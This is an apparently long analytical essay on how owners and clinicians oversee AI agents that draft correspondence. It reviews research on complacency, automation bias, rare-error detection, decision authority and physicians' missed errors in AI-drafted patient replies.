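The experiment is weaker evidence that people check a system less because it is reliable. It compared steady reliability with changing reliability, and some of the people who missed so many failures were using a system that was consistently poor. Perhaps they settled into a habit that nothing prompted them to reconsider. An agent's reliability may vary a great deal between scheduling a call and answering a complaint, but if its errors produce no visible sign of failure, it will look steady to its owner. Half-hour sessions with gauges are also very different from months of correspondence.

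### Errors that are too rare to expect

People can also open every draft and still miss the errors, because they are bad at finding things that rarely appear. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues demonstrated it in 2005 by having people search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did.

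Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the usual explanation of why people miss rare targets. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, and they stop searching an image sooner if they haven't found anything. Haste also seems to cause part of the effect in the laboratory, since observers who can correct their last answer catch some of their own mistakes. A delay before an email goes out might help for the same reason, though only with errors that the person almost noticed the first time.

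People miss targets even more often when they are much rarer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a mobile game in which players look for illegal items in X-ray images of luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

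The effect also occurs outside games and among experts. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe had breast-imaging specialists read the same cancer cases in two settings. The specialists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 per cent when cancers were common.

An agent that makes few errors creates similar conditions. Suppose it gets 1 per cent of the workshop's replies wrong. At 40 messages a day, that is two bad replies and 198 good ones in a five-day week. If only one error in ten is a conflict between two separate messages, like the one about the oak, such conflicts turn up about once in 1,000 messages, or every five weeks. In the luggage game, players usually missed items this rare.

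The percentages can't be applied directly to owners, since reading a reply is not much like scanning a picture. The game's players were also working quickly, while an owner can take as long as they like. But an owner may find errors harder to spot than the players did, because an outdated delivery date looks exactly like a current one, while a weapon in an X-ray looks different from a hairdryer.

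### When it makes sense not to check

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes their complaint that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator". People can't watch several things continuously, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. Researchers therefore can't conclude that someone was careless from a missed failure without first working out how often that person should have looked.

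Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that when people make mistakes with computer aids, the cause may be the difficulty of making decisions under uncertainty, even though complacency often seems the natural explanation. How a person uses the computer's help can depend on the details of the case, the person's skills and the design of the aid.

Checking a reliable agent's replies can cost more than it saves. The expected value of checking a reply is the chance that it contains an error, times the chance that the owner would notice the error, times the loss it would cause. Suppose the agent gets 1 per cent of replies wrong, the owner would notice 80 per cent of the errors, and an error costs $100 on average. Checking one reply is then worth 0.01 × 0.8 × $100, or $0.80. If a check takes a minute and the owner values their time at $60 an hour, it costs $1, so the owner loses 20 cents per check on average.

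By this reasoning, people should check an agent less often as it improves. The low-prevalence effect steepens the decline, because people also notice a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. If owners missed errors at the rates in the 2005 experiment, reducing the agent's error rate tenfold, from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, would reduce the value of a check twelvefold, from $8.40 to $0.70.

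But the cost of an error varies widely between messages. Suppose an error would cost $10 in 36 of the day's 40 replies and $910 in the other four, which still averages $100. Checking all 40 costs $40 and saves an expected $32. Checking only the four important ones costs $4 and saves about $29. So it makes sense to check selectively, and an owner who checked nothing would be complacent even by Moray and Inagaki's standard.

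To check selectively, the owner has to know which four replies matter. Some are obvious, such as a quotation for a large order. But the supplier's message on Monday looked like one of the other 36, and the owner would have seen that it mattered only if they knew that a customer's table depended on that oak.

### What the calculation leaves out

Checking is also the owner's best source for the 1 per cent error rate, so an owner who stops checking no longer learns how often the agent is wrong. The rate might rise if the maker changed the underlying model, or if the workshop started selling to hotels, whose requests are more complicated. At 5 per cent, a check would be worth $4 instead of $0.80, but the owner would still be using the old figure and would decide not to check.

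Tan et al. describe the same difficulty in automated systems that get worse without warning. Operators have to infer the decline from a few scattered errors while carrying on with their work. An owner who checks only lightly has very little evidence to infer it from. If 5 per cent of the agent's replies contain an error, an owner who reads one reply every working day and notices 80 per cent of errors has a 4 per cent chance of finding one on any given day, and about a 44 per cent chance of finding none in 20 working days.

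Complaints reveal some of the agent's mistakes, but they come late and don't cover everything. A customer whose table doesn't arrive will ring, but one who was quoted too low a price probably won't, and one who found a reply unhelpful may just buy a table elsewhere.

The stakes can also change without the owner noticing. If the workshop gets the date for a table wrong, it might ordinarily apologize and offer a discount. The mistake would be far more serious if the customer had mentioned, in a message the agent answered, that the table was for a wedding. An owner who hadn't seen that message would still base the calculation on the ordinary loss.

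The calculation also counts only the errors a check would catch. Reading Monday's reply accepting the supplier's new date would have told the owner that the oak was late, which they needed to know on Thursday. But if accepting the date was the right decision, the check would have caught no error, and the calculation would count the minute as wasted. For someone who depends on the mail to know how their business stands, a check that finds no error can still be worth more than the time it takes. How much more is hard to estimate and would vary from message to message.

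### Following a wrong answer

The calculation also assumed that an owner who reads a reply has an 80 per cent chance of noticing an error in it. Recent experiments on automation bias suggest that this figure may be too high, even for people who have everything they need to spot the error.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Some participants could consult a chatbot beside each problem. The researchers had secretly instructed it to answer some problems correctly and to give the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

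In the first experiment, with 359 people in a laboratory, participants without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the problems. Participants with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was set to give right answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened it for slightly more than half of the problems. When they opened it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80 per cent of the time. Although roughly half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, they were also about 12 points more confident in their answers, on a 100-point scale, than people who worked alone.

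Shaw and Nave see this as the uncritical acceptance they call cognitive surrender. But the 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach unaided, and people without a chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong. Someone who had already concluded that the ball cost 10 cents and then saw the chatbot give the same answer would count as having surrendered. People may also have opened the chatbot mostly for problems they couldn't solve. The drop in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent is a safer measure of the harm because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. That drop is still large, considering that it includes the problems people answered without opening the chatbot.

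Two further experiments tested the effects of time pressure and of payment with immediate feedback. In one, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. In the other, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. The percentages below cover only the problems for which people opened the chatbot.

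| Experiment and condition | Followed the chatbot when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First: no time limit or payment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second: no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second: 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third: no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third: payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Time pressure made people less accurate but did not reliably change how well they told good advice from bad. Payment and feedback led people to reject wrong answers about twice as often, without making them more suspicious of right ones. They still followed the chatbot in more than half of the cases where it was wrong.

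The third experiment can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. This matters for correspondence because an owner has plenty of money at stake, but nobody tells them, seconds after they approve a reply, whether it was correct. If most of the benefit came from the feedback, an owner would get little of that benefit.

These experiments don't show that a good record makes people more deferential. The chatbot was wrong about half the time, and seven problems were too few for it to build up a record. People deferred to it anyway, perhaps because of what they already thought of chatbots. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. This correlation fits the idea that trust makes people less careful, but doesn't prove it. Shaw and Nave leave open whether trust grows or shrinks with experience.

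The participants also had to ask for the chatbot's answer, whereas an agent in draft mode shows its owner a finished reply, which could make deferring even easier. But an owner reading about their own customers may pay more attention than someone solving puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem.

### Does experience or training protect people?

Radiologists are a good test of whether experts resist bad advice, because they know their subject and take errors seriously. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system, that the researchers had chosen themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

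| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. When the false suggestion made an image seem more suspicious than it was, the inexperienced radiologists were more than three times as biased as the very experienced ones. The study compared right suggestions with wrong ones, so it doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have rated the images without any suggestions. It also predates most current AI systems and used a fake one, so it is evidence of how people defer to suggestions but not of how often a real system would mislead them.

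Readers of brain scans did better in a smaller 2025 study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel, inexperienced readers called 63 per cent unremarkable without AI but only 23 per cent with it. The figure fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the lack of change in the most experienced group could easily be luck.

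In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. A second person in the workshop's office would therefore not guarantee that errors were caught, particularly if each person assumed the other had read the draft.

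Their conclusion about prevention is reasonably well supported if it means that no measure removes the bias completely. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, cites a trial in which wrong advice from an AI misled physicians who had been trained to understand such systems. But the payment and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment clearly reduced deference, and warnings partly helped in the experiments on false records.

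Deferring to a system that is usually right can improve results overall, even though it leads people to make some errors they would have avoided alone. Sánchez judges the evidence of harm from relying on AI, which comes from single or limited studies, to be weaker than the evidence of benefit. In a randomised trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the work of reading the images by 44 per cent.

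The radiologists could find the evidence against a wrong suggestion in the image in front of them. Similarly, if a draft promised a dining table in two days, an owner would know from experience that this was impossible. But experience wouldn't reveal the error in Thursday's draft, because the date it gives is plausible and was correct until Monday.

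## How does lost knowledge turn into missed errors?

An owner's lost knowledge matters more for some of the agent's mistakes than for others. Anyone can notice a reply that breaks off mid-sentence, but only someone who knows the date has changed can notice that Thursday's reply gives the old one.

### What a checker needs to know

Errors in replies fall into three groups, according to what someone needs in order to recognise them.

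| What the checker needs | Example | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone | A sentence is garbled | Anyone who reads the reply |
| The record | The reply gives the old date for the table | Anyone who compares it with the supplier's message, including another AI |
| Private knowledge | The reply quotes full price to a customer whom the owner promised a discount by telephone | Only the owner |

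In practice, the difference between the last two groups depends partly on what the owner remembers. An owner who remembers the supplier's message spots the wrong date immediately, but one who doesn't would have to search the mailbox, and few people do that for a reply that looks right. The wrong date is then as hard to catch as a broken promise that nobody wrote down, unless someone or something routinely checks the record.

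Better agents will probably make fewer of the errors that the text or the record can expose, so a growing share of the remaining errors may take private knowledge to catch. Software development offers some support for this. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) compares AI and human comments on the files that tell coding agents how to work on a project. Formatting accounted for 19.0 per cent of the AI reviewers' comments and 2.8 per cent of the people's, while missing content accounted for 5.4 and 24.6 per cent respectively. In a separate test, three AI reviewers with access to the whole project together raised only 6.9 per cent of 1,912 valid concerns that people had raised. That test is lopsided because it doesn't count valid concerns that the AI reviewers raised and people missed. Still, the AI reviewers did not learn from the full record what people thought should be there.

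### Messages that never appear

An agent can also fail by leaving something out. If it omits a customer's complaint from the morning summary, the owner has no faulty sentence to notice.

AI checkers are particularly bad at detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested them on notes of medical consultations. They removed a fact from some notes, added or altered one in others, and had AI judges score each faulty note and the correct version. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling the two apart when a fact had been added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when one had been removed, where 0.5 is chance. The judges did better when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 36.9 per cent of the notes with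 omissions.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. But those physicians were reviewing a note for mistakes. An owner whose agent leaves out a complaint has nothing to review, and will miss it unless they expected to hear from that customer.

### A simple model of the catch rate

The catch rate for existing replies is the share of their errors that the owner catches. It equals the share of replies the owner inspects multiplied by their chance of recognising an error in a reply they inspect. The numbers below are invented to show how the two factors interact.

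Suppose the workshop's agent writes 200 replies a week and two contain errors. The owner can recognise one error from the text or the record, and does so 90 per cent of the time when they inspect the reply. Recognising the other requires private knowledge, such as who was promised what. On inspecting that reply, an owner who follows the workshop's orders closely recognises the error 80 per cent of the time, but one who has lost track of the promises does so only 30 per cent of the time.

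| Replies inspected | Errors caught per week by an informed owner | Errors caught per week by an owner who has lost track | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.1 |

Lost knowledge reduces the number of errors the owner catches by 29 per cent in both rows. Over 50 weeks, an owner who inspects every reply misses 25 more errors. An owner who inspects a fifth of the replies misses only five more, because this owner was already missing most errors and knowing about a promise helps only with replies the owner opens. With these numbers, inspecting less adds more missed errors than knowing less. An informed owner who cuts inspection from 100 to 20 per cent misses another 1.36 errors a week, or 68 over 50 weeks.

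Knowledge and inspection also affect each other. An owner who reads all 200 replies learns a lot about their orders, so they are unlikely to stay badly informed unless they skim. Lost knowledge may also lead people to stop inspecting. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who weigh the effort of checking against its benefits. It proves that a tiny difference in the ability to detect errors can lead one worker to check and another to delegate without checking, even if neither is biased. The paper compares different workers, but the same reasoning might apply to one owner whose knowledge fades. The owner could keep checking for months and then stop quite suddenly because it no longer seemed worth the effort.

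The catch rate also leaves out the harm an owner can do by "correcting" a good reply. Suppose the agent had connected the two messages and drafted a reply giving the customer a later date for the table. An owner who still believed the oak was coming on the original date might change the table's date back to the earlier one, introducing the mistake that checking is supposed to prevent.

### Knowing where to look

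The 20 per cent row in the table assumes that the owner picks replies at random, but knowledge of the orders also helps people choose what to inspect. Suppose an informed owner picks 40 replies that include 60 per cent of the errors. They would catch 0.6 × 1.7, or 1.02, errors a week, while an owner who had lost track of the orders and picked at random would still catch 0.24. The difference of 0.78 is larger than the difference when owners inspect every reply. Recognising errors better therefore helps an owner who inspects few replies only a little, but knowing which replies to inspect may help a great deal. How well real owners would choose is unknown.

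An owner who knows the current facts can also catch an error in a reply they never read. Suppose the owner knows the new date for the oak but hasn't opened Thursday's reply. On Friday the customer rings to say that two friends will help carry the table in on the date the agent confirmed. The owner knows the table can't be ready by then, checks the thread and finds the mistake while there is still time to apologise. An owner who doesn't know the new date would find nothing odd in the call, because it fits what they already believe.

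Even outdated knowledge can help people notice errors. An owner who remembers only the original delivery date will be surprised when no oak arrives that day, although by then there may be little time to warn the customer. If the agent had also ordered the oak, the owner might not know a delivery was due at all.

A surprise may also make people check more afterwards. A participant quoted in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, found that an AI had cited a non-existent article and said the discovery "snapped me out of it".

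### When a better agent makes up for worse checking

The number of errors that reach customers equals the number of replies, times the error rate, times the share of errors that nobody catches. If an agent makes errors in 2 per cent of 200 weekly replies and the owner catches 60 per cent of them, 200 × 0.02 × 0.4 = 1.6 errors a week reach customers. If the owner switches to an agent with an error rate of 0.5 per cent, but catches only 20 per cent of the errors because they now know less and check less, 200 × 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.8 errors a week reach customers, half as many as before.

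The new arrangement lets fewer errors through if its error rate times the share of errors missed is lower than the old one's:

new error rate × (1 − new catch rate) < old error rate × (1 − old catch rate)

In this example, the right-hand side is 0.8 per cent. Customers are no better or worse off if the new agent has an error rate of 1 per cent and the owner catches 20 per cent of its errors. If the new agent's error rate is below 0.8 per cent, the owner could stop checking altogether and customers would still be better off. A careful checker has more to lose, because an owner who had been catching 95 per cent of the old agent's errors would need an unchecked replacement to make fewer than one error per 1,000 replies. The same comparison works for an owner who used to answer the mail personally, since people also make errors such as promising wrong dates.

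The result can reverse when severity is included by multiplying each side by the average cost of an uncaught error. At $100 each, the original 1.6 errors cost $160 a week, so the new agent's 0.8 errors are an improvement only if they cost less than $200 each on average. They might well cost more if better agents mostly eliminate garbled sentences rather than broken promises. Errors may also cost more when the owner takes longer to discover them.

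A better AI may not reduce the number of uncaught errors. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a person who checks each piece of AI work for exactly as long as it is worthwhile. As the AI improves, the person spends less time checking, and the additional errors they miss cancel out the improvement. The work gets faster but no more accurate until the AI's error rate is too low for checking to be worthwhile. After that, further improvements in the AI reduce uncaught errors.

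The threshold is the average time it takes to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost by missing it and the time it takes to fix it. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to fix and 600 to deal with if missed, so the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85 per cent. If an AI makes errors more often than that, errors get through in about 0.85 per cent of cases. Reducing an agent's error rate from 4 to 2 per cent would therefore save its owner time, but customers would see just as many mistakes.

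In this model, lost knowledge directly increases the number of missed errors. If an owner takes twice as long to find an error because they have to look things up, the threshold doubles to 1.7 per cent, and twice as many errors get through from any agent with an error rate above that. But the model assumes that people know the true error rate and check accordingly. When Lijo told an AI reviewer that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5 per cent of briefs, compared with none when told the true rate. This result does not show whether people would react as strongly.

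### Having the final say without having control

An owner who has to approve every reply can still have little influence over their content. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. They were writing about companies and governments, where a principal may overrule a subordinate, called the agent. A principal who knows too little to improve on the agent's proposal will sensibly approve it unchanged, which gives the agent real authority. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) suggests using this distinction to study human control of AI. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) points out that a system can gain real authority by choosing which options to present, even if managers still sign off on decisions. For example, a Monday draft might leave out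 the second timber merchant.

Aghion and Tirole's model shows how much effort a principal will put into staying informed. It uses five quantities:

- B is what the principal gains from the option that is best for them.
- α (alpha) is the share of B that the principal gets, on average, from the option the agent prefers. It is at most 1, and it measures how well the agent's aims match the principal's.
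- E is the principal's effort to stay informed, measured as the probability that they learn which option is best.
- e is the probability that the agent learns what the options are worth and so can propose one.
- g(E) is the cost of the principal's effort. Each additional bit of effort costs more than the last.

With probability E, the principal is informed and gets B. Otherwise they depend on the agent, which has a proposal with probability e, and that proposal is worth αB on average. The principal's expected payoff is therefore EB + (1 − E)αeB − g(E). Raising E makes it more likely that the principal gets B and less likely that they have to settle for an average of αeB. It is worth raising E until the marginal cost of effort, g′(E), equals the difference:

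g′(E) = B − αeB = B(1 − αe)

Suppose the best answer to a message is worth $100 to the workshop. If the agent has a proposal 60 per cent of the time and its proposals are worth half as much as the best answer, an uninformed owner can expect $30, and being informed adds $70. If the agent has a proposal 95 per cent of the time and its proposals are worth 90 per cent as much as the best answer, an uninformed owner can expect $85.50, and being informed adds only $14.50. The owner therefore gains less from staying informed when the agent is well informed and well aligned.

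The equation depends on how the owner uses the agent. Aghion and Tirole also consider a principal who investigates only after receiving a proposal, as an owner in draft mode might. Because the agent has already found something to propose, e no longer matters. In another version, the principal can't overrule the agent, so the principal's knowledge is useful only when the agent has no proposal. That resembles send mode, except that an owner can often correct a sent message, though doing so has drawbacks.

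| Arrangement | Value of being informed | When e = 0.6 and α = 0.5 | When e = 0.95 and α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner follows the mail independently and can overrule the agent | B(1 − αe) | $70 | $14.50 |
| Owner investigates only after seeing a draft | B(1 − α) | $50 | $10 |
| Agent decides and the owner can't overrule it | B(1 − e) | $40 | $5 |

The effort that checking takes also matters. Aghion and Tirole show that principals lose control when they have too many matters to follow, and are more likely to approve urgent decisions without checking them. An owner with 40 messages a day and a customer waiting for an answer may face both problems.

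Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, tested the model in experiments with 504 people, mostly students in Zurich. Pairs chose among cards with hidden payoffs, and each person could spend money on a chance of learning what the cards were worth. Principals who learned the payoffs always chose the card best for them. Principals who did not learn them followed the agent's recommendation 94.1 per cent of the time. Effort varied with the incentives broadly as the model predicts, but whoever had the final say put in more effort than predicted. Many principals also kept the final say when giving it up would have earned them more. Owners may therefore stay better informed than the equation implies, at least while they feel the decisions are theirs.

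Paying someone else to check the replies would not necessarily solve the problem. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove that if a checker's pay depends only on how accurate the final work is, the pay needed to motivate effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. In the simplest schemes, this minimum pay is inversely proportional to the error rate, so it quadruples when the error rate falls from 2 to 0.5 per cent. They assume that the checker cares only about money and effort, but a conscientious employee might keep checking anyway.

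### What the authority model leaves out

In Aghion and Tirole's equation, it is rational for the owner to learn less. They save effort, and if e and α rise while everything else stays the same, they end up better off. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapts the model to show that an organisation can sometimes do better with a less capable AI, because a very good one leads staff to put in less effort. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also concludes that people and AI may perform best together when the AI is of lower quality. But in Athey and colleagues' version, the person putting in less effort is an employee whose interests differ from the organisation's. The workshop's owner bears the losses personally, so the equation alone gives them no reason to want a worse agent.

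Parts of the original model do not apply to AI agents. A human subordinate whose boss keeps overruling them may stop looking for good ideas, which gives the boss a reason not to interfere. An AI agent presumably searches the mailbox just as thoroughly however often its owner rejects its drafts. The model also assumes that the principal knows e and α, but an owner who rarely checks does not.

More importantly, the model treats each decision separately. An owner who reads the supplier's message to decide about Monday's delivery also learns something they will need on Thursday, but the equation counts only Monday's benefit. It therefore understates the value of staying informed whenever knowing one message helps the owner handle another.

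*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar problem for whole communities. In the model, people who work something out for themselves learn about their own situation and add a little to shared knowledge. Advice from AI replaces some of that effort. Each person makes better decisions in the short run, but shared knowledge can shrink over time and may eventually disappear, because people don't consider how their learning benefits others. An owner who works alone would benefit later from their own learning, and could take that into account if they foresaw it. In a workshop where one person deals with suppliers and another with customers, the first might see no reason to follow the timber orders closely, even though the second depends on that knowledge.

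The model also assumes that people know when they are uninformed, and so can defer to the agent or find out more. But the workshop's owner, whose information is out of date, could carefully compare Thursday's draft with what they remember and approve it because the two agree.

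## How often do people catch errors in replies drafted for them?

The catch rates for the workshop's owner were invented. The closest measured rates come from medicine, where an AI drafts replies to messages that patients send their doctors through an online portal. A clinician then edits, discards or sends each draft, as in draft mode. The volume of mail is also similar. Primary care physicians get almost 50 patient messages a day, according to Biro and Ratwani in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*.

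### Four planted errors

In a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025, Joshua Biro, Raj Ratwani and their colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply to review and edit. Four of the drafts contained errors, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*.

| Error in the draft | What a reviewer needed to notice it |
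|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | The text alone, for someone who knows the medicine |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition that signs of a possible blood clot were urgent | The patient's message and medical knowledge |
| A stomach bug suggested for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes | The message about the child and medical knowledge |

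The physicians could have caught all four errors using only the messages in front of them and general medical knowledge.

On average, the 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one caught all four. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five flagged the ketoacidosis. Because the average is so close to that minimum, physicians must have missed the typo nearly as often as the medical emergencies. Gaps in medical knowledge are therefore unlikely to be the main explanation, although some physicians may have seen the typo and thought it harmless.

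Between 35 and 45 per cent of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65 per cent missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. Someone can shorten a reply or add a friendly line without questioning its content, so an owner who always changes a few words before approving a draft could easily overestimate how well they are checking it.

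In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 90 per cent of the 20 physicians called the drafts trustworthy, 75 per cent safe and 70 per cent accurate. Nineteen had sent at least one draft containing an error, so at least 14 both considered the drafts safe and sent a faulty one.

According to PcMED Project's outline of the design, every physician worked from drafts and no comparison group wrote unaided, so the experiment can't show that the drafts caused the misses. A physician who hadn't kept up with vaccination guidance would have given outdated advice anyway, and some might have suspected a stomach bug without the draft. The experiment does show that most of these errors remained in replies that a qualified person had approved.

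The two-thirds figure is also only a rough guide to real clinics, because it rests on four errors and 20 people. No patient was at risk, which may have made the physicians less careful. But errors were common, at four in 18 drafts, which should have made them easier to catch. Biro and Ratwani suggest several explanations, including complacency and a tendency to accept drafts that match one's expectations, but the results don't show which of these applied.

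### Answers with and without a draft

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared working from AI drafts with writing unaided. Nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a draft by the AI model GPT-4o, and a third told the AI what to change in its draft. Other doctors from the group then rated the answers without knowing which method their colleagues had used.

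| | Written from scratch | Draft edited directly | Draft revised by instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in characters | 90 | 335 | 352 |
| Average time per answer | 52 seconds | 28 seconds | 46 seconds |
| Share of drafts changed | n/a | 23.6% | 35.4% |
| Harmful ratings | 14 | 7 | 5 |

The answers that began as drafts were more accurate and more complete, and raters judged fewer of them harmful. So a person who misses some of an AI's errors may still send better replies than they would have written alone. The physicians in Biro's simulation might also have done worse without drafts.

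The time savings came from the drafts that doctors didn't change. Editing a draft directly took them about 50 seconds, hardly less than writing an answer from scratch. Judging by the averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unchanged, enough time to read about 60 words once. People who use drafts to save time therefore have a reason to find them acceptable.

One doctor said he edited "only where there was strong disagreement". In one draft, patients were allowed to wash their hair a week after surgery. He would have said two weeks, but he left it because it was "not completely wrong". He had noticed the difference, so knowing more would not have changed the reply. A furniture maker who normally lets an oil finish harden for two weeks might similarly approve a draft that allows one. Each concession may be small, but the customer receives the agent's policy in place of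 the owner's, under the owner's name.

The doctors did correct some plain mistakes. Two of them removed a draft's false assurance that surgeons put no needle in the eye during the operation. But the questions were general and included no patient history, so the study tested the doctors' professional knowledge, not their memory of a particular person's affairs.

### The draft as a first opinion

Someone who writes a reply from scratch has to decide what the message calls for, while someone who reviews a draft sees a proposed answer before reaching their own and only has to decide whether it is good enough. *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (2024) describes this as clinicians moving from "Experts" to "Judges".

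Chen, Guevara and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond*, found signs that AI drafts affect what clinicians tell patients. Six cancer specialists in Boston answered messages from imaginary patients, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they were fit to send. Their own replies averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to the original drafts than to the doctors' own replies. The GPT-4 drafts contained more explanation and advice on self-care than the doctors' own replies, but were less likely to include instructions to come in or details of what the doctor would do next.

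The doctors also agreed with each other more when they used drafts. Agreement on the content of their replies rose from 0.10 to 0.52, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the AI's assessment of the patient as well as its wording.

Busy doctors may instead have wanted to explain more all along, and kept the drafts' explanations because they were good. The doctors also always wrote their own replies first, so practice or fatigue could have contributed to the difference. But a draft that leaves out an instruction to come in still reads as complete, so a reviewer has to think of the missing instruction unprompted.

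The same doctors judged that 7.1 per cent of the drafts risked severe harm if sent unedited, and 0.6 per cent risked death, mostly because the draft was wrong about how urgent the problem was. These figures count only the dangers the doctors noticed, so they don't measure how often reviewers catch errors, and they would leave out the errors that a reviewer is likely to send.

A clumsy sentence can be a sign to a reviewer that the writer misunderstood something, but an AI usually writes as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the Boston study, reports that the doctors thought a person had written 31 per cent of the AI's drafts. Long drafts are also harder to check. One of the Indian eye doctors called the drafts a "maze of information", and said it wasn't trivial to read eight lines and decide what to add or delete.

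Drafts may also ask too few questions. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) used software to classify the content of clinicians' replies and AI drafts. About 36 per cent of the clinicians' replies asked about symptoms, compared with 2 per cent of drafts from small AI models without special guidance. Adapting the models raised their figure to 29 per cent, so the problem is fixable. It matters for awareness because people learn about a situation partly by asking questions. An owner replying to the timber supplier personally might have asked how firm the new date was, but a draft that accepts the date gives the owner no prompt to ask.

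### Why clinicians use so few drafts

In real clinics, people do not use most of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, a 2025 study of 75 health professionals in New York, found that they used 19.4 per cent. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists other live trials with rates of 12, 17.5 and 20 per cent. In one of them, clinicians used only 2.6 per cent of drafts with little or no editing.

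Those figures seem to show much more caution than the simulation, where over a third of physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. But people can decline a draft for reasons unrelated to errors. In New York, the system drafted an answer to every message, including the 80 per cent that received no reply. If the 19.4 per cent counts those drafts, it could not have been higher than about 20 per cent.

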